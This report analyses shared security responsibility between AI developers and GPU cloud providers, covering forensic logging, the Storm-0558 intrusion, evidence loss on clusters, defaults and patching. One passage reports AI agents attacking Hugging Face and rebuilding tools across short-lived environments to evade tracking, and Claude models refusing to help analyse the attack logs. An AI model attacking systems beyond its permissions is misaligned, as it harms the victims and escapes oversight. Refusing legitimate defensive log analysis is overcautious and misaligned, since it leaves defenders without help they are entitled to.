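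A memory image is a copy of everything in a server's memory at one moment. It may contain the weights and their encryption keys, so the customer has to guard it as carefully as a checkpoint, including when sending it to an outside investigator. On a server with confidential computing, the provider can't make a readable image, so the customer has to make one from inside the protected machine.

Whether the evidence still exists depends on settings and timing.

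| Evidence | Recorded by default? | How long it lasts | Can the customer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity | Usually, in some form | Depends on the provider's default and the customer's settings | Usually, but the detail may depend on the licence |
| Reads of stored files | Often not | As set by the customer or provider, from the day logging starts | Usually, once logging is on |
| Network flows | Varies | Varies | Usually only for its own machines |
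| Host and container events | Basic events only | Until someone rebuilds the server, unless a copy is elsewhere | Yes on bare metal, partly on the other services |
| BMC and DPU logs | Usually, in some form | Until the device overwrites them or the provider erases them | Usually only by asking |
| Memory images | No | The contents of memory disappear at a restart | Only if someone makes an image in time |

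Google Cloud advises customers who run AI work on GKE to turn on Data Access audit logs for sensitive operations, such as using encryption keys. It also advises them to log all access to model files in storage and to gather their logs in one place. Google makes customers responsible for collecting logs. A developer that follows this advice only after a theft will have no such record of the theft.

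The same guidance doesn't suggest how long to keep the logs. It lists seven AI-specific threats that customers should set up alerts for, including prompt injection and attempts to extract a model's instructions. Bulk copying of weights from storage isn't on the list, so the developer would have to write that alert itself.

On bare metal, the customer decides what its servers record and how long to keep those records. This helps a developer with a capable security team, but a team that never sets up logging will have only what the operating system records by default. With a fully managed service, the customer may be unable to log in to the machines and has to rely on the records the provider makes available.

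An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete logs or switch off logging, so the developer should send copies of the logs to a separate account that the cluster's administrators can't change.

### How the State Department noticed Storm-0558

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts hosted in Microsoft's cloud. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts. The Board linked the group to the Chinese government. The intruders reached 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

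Microsoft's email service admits a user who presents a token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too. The intruders didn't need passwords, so stronger ones would not have kept them out.

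The State Department noticed the breach on June 15, 2023, because it had bought a more expensive licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. State's security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application accessed a mailbox. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated this alert and contacted Microsoft the next day.

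Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same logging. The licence alone would not have been enough to detect the intrusion, because the log is so large that few organisations analyse it in detail, whereas the State Department's team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. The log was still very good evidence for anyone who had it, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in it.

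Other victims had much less log data. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department about the intrusion on June 23 and switched on the extra logging, but this captured only later activity. Microsoft could not supply the earlier MailItemsAccessed records because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. It had other logs for its internal teams and shared parts of Commerce's audit records, but those parts were too incomplete for Commerce to assess the damage fully.

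Without detailed logs, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft first theorized, wrongly, that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so the centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could.

Microsoft lacked evidence too. It normally kept logs for 30 days, so although it dated the first access to May 15, the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know.

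Some of the most useful evidence came from a server the intruders had rented from a US hosting company, rather than from Microsoft or its customers. The government used legal process to obtain a copy of the server's disk, which the State Department later used to find another compromised account. An AI developer can't compel a hosting company to hand over a disk, which is one reason to contact the police early.

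### Wider logging, and the logs Microsoft lost

In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would give more customers worldwide detailed logs at no additional cost. The Board had not yet begun its review, so its findings can't have caused the change. Microsoft attributed the change to work with customers and CISA.

According to CISA, the expanded logs became available to all federal agencies that use Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence, and Microsoft raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. MSSP Alert's *Microsoft, CISA Collaborate to Expand Cloud Logging After China Email Hack* reports the same increase for Microsoft's standard customers. Premium customers still get longer retention and faster access to the data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging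 capabilities*.

Logs kept for 180 days would have covered the whole Storm-0558 intrusion, but they might not go back far enough to show when credentials were first stolen. In one of Mandiant's 2025 cases, attackers used AWS keys that had probably leaked three years earlier. Microsoft's change applies to email, documents and Teams messages, not to checkpoints on a training cluster.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended a broader minimum. Providers would log all access to a customer's business data, including access by their own staff. Customers could see these logs without extra charge, and providers would keep them for at least six months by default. If "business data" includes weights, a developer could see when a provider's employee opened a checkpoint through the storage service, but not when someone removed a disk.

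The Board also wanted providers to log all access to their own signing keys and to keep those logs while each key was in use and for at least two years afterwards. Such logs might have shown how Storm-0558 got the 2016 key.

Microsoft's *MC711333*, a notice to administrators, said that standard customers should have the mailbox-access log by mid-September 2024. From September 2 that year, while the free logs were still reaching customers, Microsoft failed to collect some of the security logs for several cloud services.

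Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* explains that Microsoft's attempt to fix a fault in its log-collection service triggered a bug in the software that uploads the logs. Microsoft detected the problem on September 5 but took about two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, periodically restarting the faulty software. It could not recover some of the data. The affected records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts from Sentinel, its security-monitoring product.

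Reports differ on when the problem ended. Business Insider quoted a customer notice that gave the date as September 19, while Techzine reported that Microsoft fixed it on September 30. September 19 matches the date of the workaround, so September 30 may be the date of the full repair. Microsoft said the failure was not related to a security compromise, and told Cybersecurity Dive that it had notified all affected customers.

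A customer investigating a password stolen that month might find no suspicious sign-ins and wrongly conclude that there were none. Developers can guard against such gaps by recording the same event in two places, such as the provider's storage log and the training job's own log. They can also set an alert for when a log stops receiving entries.

### Why evidence disappears on a GPU cluster

Containers and servers on a training cluster often exist only briefly. When a job ends, the control plane may delete its containers and any records inside them. These short lifetimes also make an attacker harder to follow. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they "kept rebuilding" their tools "across short-lived environments", according to Hugging Face's account, which Nanos and colleagues quote. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13, four days after it began, whereas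 a thief with a fast connection could copy a large model's weights in under an hour.

Hugging Face reportedly needed AI to make sense of the attack, but the Claude models it tried refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face, as a host of open models, may have had a commercial reason to emphasise this. A developer could still test in advance whether its chosen model will analyse attack logs.

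Automatic repairs can destroy evidence too. CoreWeave automatically stops assigning new jobs to an unhealthy server and replaces failed hardware, which helps keep a training run going. But if an intruder's program crashes a server, the provider may treat the crash as an ordinary fault and send the machine for repair. CoreWeave's division of responsibilities has no entry for preserving evidence.

The first part of this process could help an investigator, because a server that gets no new jobs keeps the contents of its disks and memory until someone restarts or repairs it. A developer could ask for the right to place a hold on such a server, so that the provider can't restart it, wipe it or rent it to anyone else. The hold should also cover the BMC's logs, which a careful provider would otherwise erase before the next rental.

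Security updates can also destroy evidence. On SageMaker HyperPod, for example, they replace each server's system disk. A team that reacts to a suspected break-in by updating every server at once could erase the best evidence of how the intruder got in. It should first copy the disks and memory of the suspect servers.

Training teams also have a reason to avoid monitoring agents, the programs that report what a server is doing. If an agent slows one server, the rest of the job may have to wait for it, and even a 1% slowdown is expensive over a long run. A team could test an agent on a few servers before the run. It could also rely more on records from the storage service and network switches, since collecting these puts little or no load on the training servers.

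Storage records are useful only if the developer can distinguish theft from normal work. The amount of data read inside the cluster is a poor guide, because restarts and evaluations also read whole models.

The pattern of reads is more informative. At a restart, each server normally reads its own slice of the checkpoint, while a thief would probably use one account or machine to read every slice. Evaluation jobs may also read every slice, so the developer would need a list of approved jobs. The State Department's rule similarly compared the applications that opened mailboxes with those that normally did.

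Logging these reads can produce a manageable amount of data. Suppose 2,000 servers each store a 7 GB slice, and the job restarts once a day for 60 days. The servers would read 120,000 slices. If each read took 100 requests, the log would have 12 million entries, which ordinary log-analysis software can handle. Logging every read of the training data could produce far more entries, so a developer might start with the checkpoints.

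### A monitoring key that could read every tenant's logs

The systems that store this evidence can also leak. One provider gave the SemiAnalysis testers, Nanos and colleagues, a dashboard that showed another tenant's machine beside their own four. They reported the mistake, kept looking, and found that the provider's monitoring key exposed every customer's data.

The data included measurements from firewalls and network switches, and the testers could find other tenants' exposed server-administration pages. An attacker could have used this information to choose targets. An attacker already inside a customer's cluster might also have used the key to watch the investigation, for example by checking whether the attacker's own programs appeared in the logs.

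The testers don't report being able to change or delete the records. They confirmed the provider's repair, which took less than a week. A customer can test for the same problem by asking what its monitoring key can read when used outside the dashboard.

Shared logins can also weaken the evidence. If several of a provider's employees use one key, like the one that opened every server on one of the test clusters, the login record will show which key was used but not who used it. An investigator who suspects an insider at the provider would then need other evidence, such as records from employees' computers. The developer should ask the provider to give each employee a separate login before the training run begins.

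### When the provider tells its customers

A developer can't assume that its provider will detect a theft first or report it quickly. In the Storm-0558 case, a customer, the US State Department, alerted Microsoft to the breach. Microsoft notified its first UK victim three days later, on June 19, and contacted the Commerce Department a week after State's report. It began notifying affected individuals on about July 4.

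The first notice can also be wrong. Microsoft told Commerce that the intruders had accessed its data on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6. If Commerce had relied on the first date, it would have missed two weeks of activity. Microsoft also published a likely explanation for the theft of the signing key in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but didn't publish a correction until March 2024.

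Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers needed the facts to judge their own risk. The Board's argument is stronger, since a provider that doesn't know how an intruder got in can't be sure it has blocked that route.

Customers may mistake even accurate warnings for spam or fraud, as some victims did with Microsoft's texts and emails. Don Bacon, a US congressman, thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He didn't learn that someone had broken into his account until the FBI contacted him a month later. An AI developer should give its provider a security contact with a telephone number that someone answers at any hour.

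Confidentiality can delay warnings too. Laws and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about victims without their consent. On a shared GPU cluster, a provider might similarly hesitate to tell one tenant that an attack came from another tenant's servers. The developer and the provider could agree in advance that the provider will share the technical evidence even if it has to withhold the other tenant's name.

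The documents that divide security work between provider and customer contain little about what the provider will do after a breach. CoreWeave's technical page has no entry for breach notices, and the incident advice in Google Cloud's AI security guidance covers only what the customer should do. A developer therefore has to check its contract for the provider's promises and any deadlines.

The most important contract term is probably the one that sets when the provider's deadline to give notice begins. If it begins only once the provider confirms a breach, the provider can investigate for weeks without telling the developer. Microsoft was slow to contact CISA about Storm-0558 because it wanted more certainty first. A deadline that begins when the provider has reasonable grounds for suspicion would produce some false alarms, but the developer could save its logs and replace its keys while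 the investigation continues. The Board similarly recommended that providers be open about what they don't yet know and promptly correct their mistakes.

### Preparing to investigate

NIST uses the term "forensic readiness" for the ability to collect digital evidence quickly and effectively, at the lowest possible cost, by dealing with known obstacles in advance. Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2024) provide a method for achieving it in *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture*. They take a list of obstacles to cloud investigations, which ExecutiveGov puts at 62, and assess how each would affect an investigation if a given function of a typical cloud system were involved in an attack. An organisation using the method then decides which obstacles it has to reduce.

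Investigators often have to examine virtual machines with techniques designed for physical ones. This is less of an obstacle on bare metal, where the customer has a whole server, though the provider still owns the disks and may want to reuse them.

Herman and colleagues intend their method for architects and customers as well as investigators, and they encourage users to adapt it. It covers cloud systems in general, so an AI developer would need to extend it to problems such as automatic server replacement and the loss of data in GPU memory at a restart.

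The developer could look for those problems by rehearsing a breach before a run starts. It could copy some harmless files from one server to an outside address, then ask its security team to work out what happened. The team would ask the provider for the BMC log, the network records and a hold on the server, and note how long each request took. If the provider needs two weeks to find a log that it keeps for only ten days, the developer can try to renegotiate before the run starts.

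## The case against shared responsibility, and the alternatives

A better contract can close some of the security gaps between a developer and its cloud provider, but critics think many of these gaps come from the shared-responsibility model itself. Under the alternatives, providers would do more of the security work or make their products harder to use unsafely.

### Four criticisms

The bluntest criticism is that the model works as a disclaimer. HackerNoon's *The Dangerous Comfort of Shared Responsibility in the Cloud* argues that the model teaches "boundaries of blame" rather than security. HackerNoon publishes articles by outside contributors, so the article carries little authority, but a reporter drew much the same conclusion from AWS's account of the model in 2012.

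Shared responsibility only partly works as a disclaimer for providers. Securosis' *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model* argued in June 2024, after the Ticketmaster and Santander data thefts, that people hold the provider partly responsible even when the customer misconfigured the service. The Snowflake rulings suggest that courts may at least consider the same idea.

Critics also object that the model gives tasks to the party less able to do them. Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst who now promotes Google's alternative, argues this in Security Boulevard's *Where Does Shared Responsibility Model for Security Breaks in the Real World?* (2022). He describes a provider that hands over a petabyte or two of logs and leaves the customer to find an attack in them. He asks whether anyone can really blame the customer for failing.

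Chuvakin also describes the reverse problem, in which the provider controls the repair of a flaw but the customer bears the risk and can't speed up the work. He considers this minor because the wait is short. It can be longer on a training cluster, since SageMaker HyperPod customers waited up to 20 days for an image that fixed the runc flaws.

A further criticism is that the word "shared" hides tasks that nobody does. Chuvakin thinks the customer always owns the business risk, so he rejects the simplest version of this criticism, that nobody is responsible when everybody is. But he thinks tasks get missed more often when a reseller or second cloud is involved, because each company assumes another is doing them. A training run can easily involve this many companies, as when a large cloud company resells a GPU cloud's servers in a landlord's building. Even Google Cloud concedes that the two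 sides' responsibilities for handling security incidents "aren't easily defined".

The last criticism is that shared responsibility holds customers responsible for mistakes the provider can predict. If thousands of customers leave the same unsafe setting in place, the provider can expect the next one to do so too. *Cloud Security Breaches*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, nevertheless counts running a system "with all default configurations" as a customer's failure.

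US senators suggested to the Federal Trade Commission that AWS shared some of the blame for the Capital One breach, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Microsoft and Google had built protections against that kind of attack into their products, and AWS had not.

### Gartner's 99%

The best-known figure in this debate is a forecast by Gartner, an IT research company, that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), published on Gartner's site, presents the forecast without supporting data.

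Gartner first made the forecast four years earlier, with a lower number and a different deadline. Gartner (2015) listed it last among ten predictions for the coming years, which also included a prediction that more than 3 million workers would have a "robo-boss" by 2018.

| Where it appeared | Share that would be the customer's fault | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner press release, October 2015 | 95% | Through 2020 |
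| Gartner press release, August 2018 | At least 95% | Through 2022 |
| Palo Alto Networks page quoting Gartner, undated | At least 99% | Through 2023 |
| Panetta's article, October 2019 | 99% | Through 2025 |

The 2015 press release gives one piece of evidence, that only a "small percentage" of incidents had resulted from vulnerabilities that were the provider's fault, but it doesn't give the percentage or the number of incidents. *Why cloud security is everyone's business*, by the Gartner analyst Jay Heiser, repeats the claim about incidents and adds that providers have strong commercial reasons to invest in security and can afford experienced staff and round-the-clock monitoring. These are good reasons to expect most failures to start on the customer's side, but they don't show whether the share is 95% or 80%.

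Nobody can properly check the forecast, even though 2025 is over, because neither the 2015 release nor Panetta's article defines a failure or explains how to decide whose fault it was. Storm-0558, for example, could count as one failure by Microsoft or as 22, one for each organisation the intruders reached. If leaving an unsafe default in place counts as the customer's fault, as ISACA assumes, the percentage will be high partly because of that definition.

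Companies with a commercial interest also helped spread the figure. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes it beside another Gartner forecast, that customers who use a certain kind of security product will cut incidents caused by misconfiguration by 80%. Civil Service World's *Clouds Are Secure* shows that the telecoms company BT gave away free copies of the Gartner report that was the source of the 2022 version.

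Chuvakin accepts the figure of 99% for customers' share of cloud security failures because it matches his experience, but he argues in *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (Security Boulevard, 2021) that it doesn't measure how safe customers are. A customer could lower the percentage by choosing an incompetent provider, which would cause more of the failures itself, while a better provider would push it towards 99.99%.

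For example, suppose customers cause 95 failures in a year and providers cause five. If the providers prevent four of theirs, the customers' share rises from 95% to about 99%, even though customers still cause 95 failures.

Heiser and Chuvakin agree that providers have more money and expertise than most of their customers. Heiser concludes that customers should worry less about the provider and more about themselves, while Chuvakin concludes that the provider should do more of the customer's work. The 99% figure can't show which of them is right.

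### The case for a division

The strongest defence of shared responsibility is that the provider doesn't know what a customer's program is supposed to do. Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the Capital One breach, Stephen Schmidt of AWS told members of Congress that AWS can't know for certain whether a firewall is misconfigured, because "only the customer truly knows what they intended". But AWS agreed to scan customers' public addresses for problems and to warn customers more readily.

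Schmidt's argument applies to training clusters too. A job that reads every slice of a checkpoint could be part of a theft or an approved evaluation, so a provider that automatically blocked such jobs would sometimes stop legitimate work.

Many customers also want control. Google Cloud describes customers as the experts on their own legal and security requirements. Frontier developers reportedly choose bare-metal servers and limit what the operator can do, so they would probably resist a provider that took over their security settings.

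Finally, dividing responsibility gives auditors something definite to test. An auditor can examine the provider's locks and patching once, and every customer can then use the result as evidence. If both companies were jointly responsible for everything, the auditor would first have to work out who was supposed to do each task.

These are good reasons to leave decisions to customers, but they don't justify unsafe defaults. In 2019, for example, AWS introduced IMDSv2, a safer version of the service that gives its servers temporary credentials. IMDSv2 makes the kind of attack used against Capital One much harder, but AWS let customers decide whether to enforce it.

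Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that by September 2024, customers enforced IMDSv2 on only 32% of their AWS servers, although 70% of servers had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks. At least 38% of servers therefore accepted the older, weaker version without appearing to need it. Two weeks of records could miss a program that runs once a month, so AWS couldn't safely have switched all these servers to IMDSv2 without warning. But it could have learned a good deal about customers' needs from their usage.

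### Google's shared fate

Google's alternative is called shared fate. The idea came from IT operations in 2016, and the provider and the customer are supposed to "work together as a team for a common goal", as Google Cloud's *It’s time for ‘shared responsibility’ to evolve. Here’s why* explains. In practice, it has three main parts:

- Google provides templates, called blueprints, with its recommended security settings already switched on. They are written as code, so a customer can use them to set up a whole environment. Google updates many of them and has outside groups test them.
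- Google advises customers on decisions such as how to organise accounts, networks and encryption keys.
- Google connects customers with insurers, who can use measurements of a customer's security to prepare a quote.

The templates address the criticism about ability because Google's experts choose the settings, so a small team doesn't have to work them out. For example, a template for a training cluster could give each job its own account and log every read of a checkpoint. The customer still has to choose the template and avoid weakening it later.

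The insurance departs less from shared responsibility than one might expect from the name "shared fate". Allianz Commercial (2021) announced the first policy with Munich Re in March 2021, and Google Cloud has since added Beazley and Chubb as partners. Google describes the insurers as taking on the risk and doesn't offer to pay for a customer's loss itself. It also says the customer remains "ultimately accountable".

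Intruder, a security company, dismisses shared fate as "just an assertion" that Google intends to take security seriously. This is too harsh a description of the templates, which customers can inspect and use. But Google's explanations of shared fate give no figures for how much the templates, advice or insurance have reduced breaches.

Google has also been slow to apply the idea to some of its own defaults. Datadog found that in September 2024, a third of Google Cloud's virtual machines had sensitive permissions over the customer's project because they used a default service account, down only slightly from 37% a year earlier. Two in three clusters on Google's managed Kubernetes service exposed their control interface to the internet, compared with almost half on AWS's.

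### Safer defaults and what they changed

CISA and partner agencies in other countries urge technology companies to make their products secure by design and by default. Secure by design means the company deals with security while building the product, so that customers don't have to make up for its weaknesses. Secure by default means the product comes with the safer setting switched on, and the customer must act to weaken it.

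AWS made one such change to its S3 storage service in April 2023, when it began turning on Block Public Access by default for every new storage bucket (a container for files). The setting prevents files from becoming public by mistake, and customers can still switch it off. Microsoft made a similar change for new Azure storage accounts in November 2023.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has measured these settings at thousands of organisations. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the November 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*.

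| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets with public access blocked | 52% | 72% | 79% |
| S3 buckets open to the public | – | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure storage containers open to the public | – | 5% | 2.6% |
| AWS servers that enforce IMDSv2 | 7% | 21% | 32% |

The share of protected S3 buckets rose considerably, but the share of public ones hardly changed. One reason is that AWS's 2023 change only extended the default block on public access to buckets that customers create with code. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, buckets had always been private by default, and the web console already switched the block on.

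The change also did not affect existing buckets. Some of the remaining public buckets are probably intentional, since companies use them for website images and other public files. Datadog's figures don't separate these from mistakes. In *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, Tafani-Dereeper (2025) described adoption of public-access blocks as "plateauing".

Azure's result looks better because the share of public containers fell by almost half. Microsoft's new default probably contributed, but the share would also fall if customers created many new private containers. That could explain the whole drop only if the total number of containers nearly doubled in about a year. The mix of Datadog's customers may also have changed.

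The clearest sign that defaults matter is the difference between new and old AWS servers. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, but only 10% of those more than a year old did. By then, AWS had turned on enforcement by default in a popular version of its Linux operating system. Customers had also become more aware of the problem, so the default doesn't explain the whole difference.

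Customers also tend to leave unsafe defaults in place. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Azure Foundry AI service creates long-lived access keys automatically, and that 97% of organisations leave this unchanged. On Amazon Bedrock, a similar service, only 17% of organisations use such keys. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an Azure customer may have keys it never uses, but a thief could still use those keys.

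All these figures measure cloud settings rather than thefts, so they are good evidence that defaults change how customers configure a cloud, but only indirect evidence that fewer customers lose data.

### Compulsory second login factors

Customers can't switch off a requirement as they can a safer default. Snowflake planned to require a second login factor after the 2024 thefts, and Microsoft and Google now require one for many cloud logins.

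Such a rule had the potential to change practice at many organisations. In 2023, Datadog found that 45% of organisations using AWS had at least one user who logged in to the web console without a second factor. Only 20% of those using Azure had a second factor for every user. Datadog's 2024 and 2026 editions don't repeat these measurements, so they can't show what the requirements achieved.

Mandatory two-factor authentication protects people's logins but not the access keys that programs use. Datadog reports that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

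### Safer defaults on a GPU cluster

Rented GPU clusters already have several changes of this kind. HyperPod offers optional automatic patching, and CoreWeave forces customers off old drivers and uses DPUs to separate tenants. Training teams want stable software, but most possible safer defaults would hardly affect stability.

| Safer default | Who could set it | Likely effect on a training run |
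|---|---|---|
| DPU in zero-trust mode | NVIDIA or the provider | Little or none |
| Management keys on the InfiniBand network | NVIDIA or the provider | Little or none |
| Firmware reinstalled before handover | Provider | A slightly later start, or a wait for a clean spare |
| Kubernetes control interface closed to the internet | Provider | Some extra set-up for remote researchers |
| Logs of checkpoint reads switched on | Provider | Storage costs |
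| A separate account for each job | Provider, with the customer's list of permissions | Some jobs fail at first because they lack a permission |
| Automatic installation of new node images | Provider | Restarts |
| Removal of old drivers by a deadline | Provider | A restart, and possibly slower training |

Only the last two rows involve changing software during a run. The provider could adopt most of the others before the customer arrives, so the need for stability is a poor reason to leave them off.

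The first two rows also show that the cloud provider is itself a customer of NVIDIA, which leaves both protections for the provider to switch on. SemiAnalysis found GPU clouds that had not set them up correctly. If AWS should expect its customers to leave unsafe defaults in place, NVIDIA should expect the same of cloud providers. Unsafe defaults left in place by the provider matter more for a developer, because it can't correct them.

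### Patching during a run

AI models that can find software flaws have sharpened the conflict over patching. Datadog found that the median cloud service had four high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in its latest figures. CoreWeave says attackers now exploit flaws within hours of discovery, and that a patch that takes 30 days is little help. It gives no source for the claim, and it sells the automation it recommends.

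CoreWeave argues that machines should enforce any security decision that can be written as a rule. If a server drifts from its approved configuration, the platform should correct it without waiting for a person. CoreWeave doesn't fully automate its own GPU driver updates, which is probably sensible because a bad driver can disrupt a training run.

Installing every update immediately can also be dangerous. Datadog found that 60% of organisations ran some software libraries less than a day old, and it recommends a waiting period because attackers sometimes plant malicious code in new releases. Other developers usually find the code within hours, so a delay of a few days may make a training cluster safer, but that doesn't justify keeping old software for two months.

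A deadline, such as the 21-day limit in AWS's EKS Auto Mode, is a reasonable compromise. Under the earlier assumptions about a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that limit would interrupt a 60-day run twice and cost $240,000, or about 0.6% of the $43.2 million rent. The customer could choose the times and combine the updates with stops it had already planned.

The deadline would be easier to accept if it applied only to security fixes. A forced move to a new driver family can also slow the run, which could delay training more than the stops themselves. Providers could reduce this risk by testing each fix with large training jobs first and publishing the results. A developer could still postpone a fix, but a named person should have to approve the delay and turn on any available workaround.

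### The calls for an AI version

In 2026, some security companies and providers called for a new division of responsibility for AI. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, published in April, comes from a company whose researchers had found and reported flaws in several AI tools. The vendors almost always replied that the problem was outside their responsibility.

The proposal copies the cloud model's three service types. For chatbots, the vendor secures the platform and the customer controls access and what data goes in. For AI browsers and plug-ins, the vendor isolates outside software and the customer checks each extension. When a company builds its own AI agents, the vendor secures the model and its infrastructure, and the company secures the system it has built.

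The proposal might make it harder for a vendor to deny responsibility for every flaw, but it could equally give the vendor a document to cite when it refuses to fix one. Google and AWS had already published divisions of responsibility when they told researchers that risky permissions were working as intended. The proposal also asks customers to vet extensions, which many have neither the staff nor the access to do well.

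The proposal also fits model training poorly, because it makes the "model provider" responsible for the underlying infrastructure. A developer that rents a cluster is a model provider, but its infrastructure belongs to someone else, and the proposal includes no role for the company that rents out the GPUs.

CoreWeave's version is closer to what a developer needs. CoreWeave urges customers to settle, before they sign a contract, who is responsible for the integrity of model weights, the origin of training data and the permissions of AI agents. That would help with tasks for which the label "shared" currently leaves responsibility unclear. It wouldn't help a customer that agreed to do something only the provider can do, or that the customer can't check. CoreWeave's own published division of responsibilities also doesn't specify who is responsible for the integrity of model weights.
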